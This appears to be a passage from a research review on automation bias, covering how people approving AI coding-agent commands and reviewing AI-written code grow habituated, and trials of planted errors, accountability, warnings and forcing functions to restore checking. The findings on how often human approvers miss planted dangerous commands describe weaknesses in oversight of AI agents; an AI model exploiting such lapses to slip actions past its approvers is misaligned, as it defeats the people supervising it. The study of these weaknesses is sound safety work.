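For that reason, the company also ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

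Either habit or habituation would produce this decline. But 83 per cent of testers missed the command before they had much practice in that session, so most of the failure was there from the start. They may have brought the habit from other software, or cared little about a test machine that was not theirs. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later group may have included more of them. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly.

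By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, so they no longer had to answer those requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

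Anthropic takes this to mean that people change how they supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. If so, they have swapped one strategy routine for another and may be checking as much as before. The figures don't measure whether they step in at the right moments. People who use a tool 750 times may also have trusted it more than other people did from the start.

Other records follow the same people over time. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a person usually reviews each proposed change before it goes into the project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents during the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments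 on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Yu, Jia and colleagues also found that approval of the agents' changes rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all with the date after accounting for that number. This is some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the agents were getting better. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because reviewers gained experience as time passed and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

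They favour habituation over justified trust because they think a reviewer who had merely gained trust would inspect the code as closely as before and so comment as much. Both steps are doubtful. Under the effort account, a sensible reviewer inspects a reliable source less. Equally close inspection need not produce as many comments either, because a comment usually points out something to fix, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line.

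A second study of the same reviewers weakens the case further. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined 10,104 of the reviewers' comments and found that they did not become shorter, less varied, less technical or less likely to ask for a specific change. Each reviewer's comments did drift over time, but not all in the same direction. Reviewers who had stopped reading carefully might be expected to write vaguer comments, but they might also write none on the changes they had skimmed. Researchers could count the faults reviewers missed only if they knew which changes contained one, as Anthropic did with its planted commands.

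## Trials of ways to make people look again

Anthropic planted dangerous commands to find out how many people would miss them. Other researchers have planted errors to teach people to check. They have also tried holding people accountable for their decisions, redesigning the screen and changing the order of the work. These measures may lead people to look up more information without improving their decisions, so the two results should be considered separately.

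### Training with an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a version of the space-capsule task to test whether trainees would check a diagnostic aid more after seeing it fail. They told all 23 engineering students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for about half of the students and none for the rest. In the test later that day, it reported nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

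Of the students who received only the warning, 80 per cent overlooked this fault until the system had reached an extreme state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults. The students who had seen it miss faults had also opened more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14. Each group had only eleven or twelve students, but the difference in missed faults was too large to put down to chance.

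However, when the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, because the first group had learned from one real miss to watch the system. The training therefore mattered only for the first failure, though in a real plant that failure may be expensive.

For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Although the aid had just missed two faults, 74 per cent of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse result in a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing.

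People seem to learn which of an aid's functions can fail, rather than to distrust the whole aid. This fits the effort account, in which people check where checking has been useful. An operator who has seen the aid recommend a wrong temperature may still not notice when it fails to report a jam, so training would have to include a failure of each kind.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives an earlier account of the experiment in which students who had seen one wrong diagnosis checked more and rarely followed another wrong one. The researchers found no difference in how long the two groups took to accept or reject a diagnosis. The extra checking lasted for the rest of the session, about two hours. The researchers did not retest the students a week later to see whether it continued.

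Teaching people about the problem may also help. In the experiment that compared pairs with individuals, Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about the two kinds of error people make with such aids and how to avoid them. The three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the third group did reliably better than the others, and it still followed 43 per cent of them. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

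These trials show that some kinds of training can reduce automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says that training and instructions cannot prevent it, which is true if "prevent" means "eliminate".

### Planted tests on the job

An aid that works well gives people few reminders that it can fail. Employers can supply reminders by planting errors in daily work, as many airports do. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1 and 4 per cent of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software shows at once whether it was planted.

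Screeners need such tests partly because people miss more targets when targets are rare. A screener who has cleared a hundred harmless bags is much like an operator who has confirmed a hundred correct diagnoses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. In one block of 250 trials, a T appeared in 10 per cent and the students received no feedback. Another block added 50 trials after which the screen showed whether there had been a T and where. Some students got these extra trials one at a time throughout the block, and others got them in a batch halfway through.

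Students found more of the rare Ts in the block with extra trials, however the researchers had arranged them, and false alarms remained rare. In later experiments, students also looked for the letter O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking suggested that students' gaze went more readily to shapes like those they had often seen planted, not that they inspected more letters. As in the training experiments, people improved only at what they had practised on.

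Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that had failed to stop people from missing rare targets. One showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, and another made them wait before answering. A delay on the restart button may therefore prevent slips without improving the operator's search.

Buser and colleagues studied an airport where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million planted images over four years, or roughly 400 each per year. Officials also sent people through security with real prohibited items nearly 1,200 times. Screeners who found more of the planted images were more likely to catch these items. The planted images therefore measure a skill that matters, but the data do not show that planting improves it, because there was no comparison group of screeners who saw none.

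It takes many planted errors to judge one person fairly. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. They confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows:

new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the present reliability and k is the factor by which the number of images increases. Doubling the number to 200 gives a reliability of 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. Buser and colleagues cite advice that a score's reliability should be at least 0.8 before the score has consequences for an individual.

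At this airport 2.9 per cent of bags contained a planted image, so a screener saw 100 planted images after about 3,450 bags. At the same rate, an operator who clears 40 stoppages a shift would see about one planted error per shift and need about 86 shifts to see 100. In slower jobs, planted errors may remind people to check long before there are enough of them to measure who is checking well.

People may also learn to recognise the planted items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners rated 600 planted images for signs of artificiality, such as threats in places where no terrorist would put them. Buser and colleagues report that screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Screeners who get better at spotting planted images may not get better at spotting real bombs, although the covert tests suggest that the two skills overlap.

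### Making people answer for their decisions

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment that used another flight simulation. According to *Check the box!*, participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students identifying friends and enemies in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent, but accountability removed this difference.

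In the travel studies, accountability also made people look up more information, but it left the gap between those with strong and weak habits unchanged. The experiments with aids could not test for this because they did not compare people by habit strength. Both sets of results would make sense if accountability makes nearly everyone more careful without changing their habits.

Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

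The tasks also differed in what extra searching could achieve. In Skitka's simulations, the correct answer was on the screen, so people who looked were likely to avoid an error. By contrast, a traveller who looks up the weather and the bus times may still have good reason to drive.

Professional pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots of computerised aircraft accountable for how they flew a simulator, which had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers found afterwards that performance did vary with how accountable the pilots themselves felt. Pilots answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. Their habits may also have been too strong for the instructions to change. The pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more careful people, since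 the experimenters had not assigned them that feeling.

### A warning that changed the search but not the choice

*Check the box!* tested a warning and a notice of responsibility. The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. In each set, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by looking beyond the summary page at the applicants' details. They could also open transcripts of a chat about each applicant's personality.

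One group received only basic instructions. Another read that similar systems make errors and that checking the dashboard's ratings was essential. A third read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
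| Detailed pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The group that read the warning visited nearly twice as many detailed pages as the group with basic instructions, though the difference was statistically reliable only for the first job. The warned group did not choose reliably more suitable applicants for either job. One reason may be that all the groups were already choosing more than four of the five, which left little room to improve. Another is that people did some of the extra checking in the chat transcripts, where they could not find the dashboard's errors. For the second job, the clearest effect of the warning was that people spent longer on these transcripts.

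Participants who visited more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants. But the warning increased checking without improving choices, so this link may partly exist because careful people both check more and choose better.

The warning also made people rate their own decisions more highly. This may at least partly reflect more checking rather than false confidence, because two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked. People who had checked more would score higher on those questions.

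The notice of responsibility had no reliable effect on checking or choices. The experimenters suggest that accountability works when people must answer for how they decide, not for the result. That probably doesn't explain this finding, because the notice told participants that they would answer questions about their reasoning. The experimenters also suggest, more plausibly, that everyone in an experiment expects someone to judge them, so the notice added little.

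Before the analysis, the experimenters also removed four people who had finished both tasks unusually fast. Those answers may have been unreliable, but people who accept a dashboard's ratings without checking them also finish fast. Excluding these four people could therefore have made over-reliance look rarer than it was.

### Changing what the screen shows

The same experiment compared two versions of the dashboard's summary page, one with a single percentage score for each applicant and one with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw the single score spent less time on the summary page (106 seconds on average for the first job, compared with 181), but they checked the applicants' details just as much and chose equally well. They may have spent less time only because one score is quicker to read than three ratings.

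On-screen warnings seem to work better when they identify where errors are likely. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on people who use chatbots and similar systems to get tasks done, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses. But when Cabrera and others described the situations in which an AI system tended to fail, people caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

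Blanchard and colleagues also report that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Explanations sometimes increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

Designers can also vary a warning's appearance so that people do not get used to it. Skitka's "Verify" prompt looked the same every time and had no effect, while small signs of novelty weakened routines in the Betsch group's experiments. But a new colour or shape gives no information about the situation, so people may learn to ignore the changes as well. A fair test would have to last long enough to detect this.

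Müller and colleagues propose showing plant operators the context of what they see, using systems that combine data from different production steps and connect the present situation with similar past ones. In our example, the message about the stopped machine might also show that the film changed that morning and which temperatures had worked with that film before.

Müller and colleagues based this proposal on a review of psychological research and did not test it with operators. The research they review supports putting the news about the film where operators already look, because people say they value information for its quality but mostly use whatever is easiest to reach. But people given too much information start to ignore or misuse it, so a screen that listed every difference from the day before could easily hide the one that mattered.

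### Asking for a judgement before giving advice

An aid could also withhold its recommendation until the operator has entered a temperature. This is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts a quick decision so that people have to think. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures on people making nutrition decisions with an AI system whose suggestions were sometimes wrong, and reported that the measures reduced over-reliance on the AI.

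People may also prefer to make their own judgment before they see an automated one. *Check the box!* cites a hiring study by Langer and others in which some people saw an automated ranking before they could study the applicants. These people were less satisfied with their decisions, and felt less capable, than people who studied the applicants first.

An operator who is asked for a judgement first can still enter the usual temperature out of habit. If the aid then recommends a different one, the disagreement may prompt the operator to check the material code. But if the aid has no data about the new film, it will also recommend the usual temperature, and the operator will take the agreement as confirmation. Asking for a judgement first therefore protects people better from errors that only the aid makes than from errors that they and the aid share.

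Bo and colleagues (2025) compared three other measures on people who used a language model's advice to answer law-school admission questions and make numerical estimates. According to Blanchard and colleagues, one measure was a disclaimer, another highlighted parts of the advice, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out. The measures reduced over-reliance but did not generally make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

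A warning can reduce over-reliance and still increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A trusting user follows all the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, and so makes 30 mistakes. After a warning, the user follows only 20 of the wrong ones but also rejects 19 (2 per cent) of the right ones and does something worse instead. Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but the user now makes 39 mistakes.

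In this example, the warning does more harm than good once the user rejects more than about 1 per cent of the good advice. That threshold would be higher if following bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice, as it might in a cockpit. A trial that counts only how often people follow bad advice will miss the harm from rejecting good advice.

### What the extra checking costs and how long it lasts

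Checking also takes time. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students took an average of 2.99 seconds to decide that there was no T in the block with extra trials, and 2.76 seconds in the block without them. The difference adds up to less than a minute over the 225 ordinary trials without a T. The feedback after the 50 extra trials took another two and a half minutes, not counting the time students spent answering them. At an airport, a screener who finds a planted threat has to inspect the same bag again without it.

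It is less clear whether the benefits last. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested their students on the same day, and Reichenbach and colleagues, Skitka, and *Check the box!* each measured the effect of warnings or failures within a single session. The airport records cover four years, but they show how well planted images measure detection, not whether screeners would have done worse without them. In the travel studies, the effect of directing people's attention to how they were choosing wore off over a series of trials, so an improvement seen in the first hour may not last a month.

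Checking can itself become routine, as it apparently did for the students who opened every reading but could not report what they had seen. A trial that measures only how many pages people open would count these students as a success.
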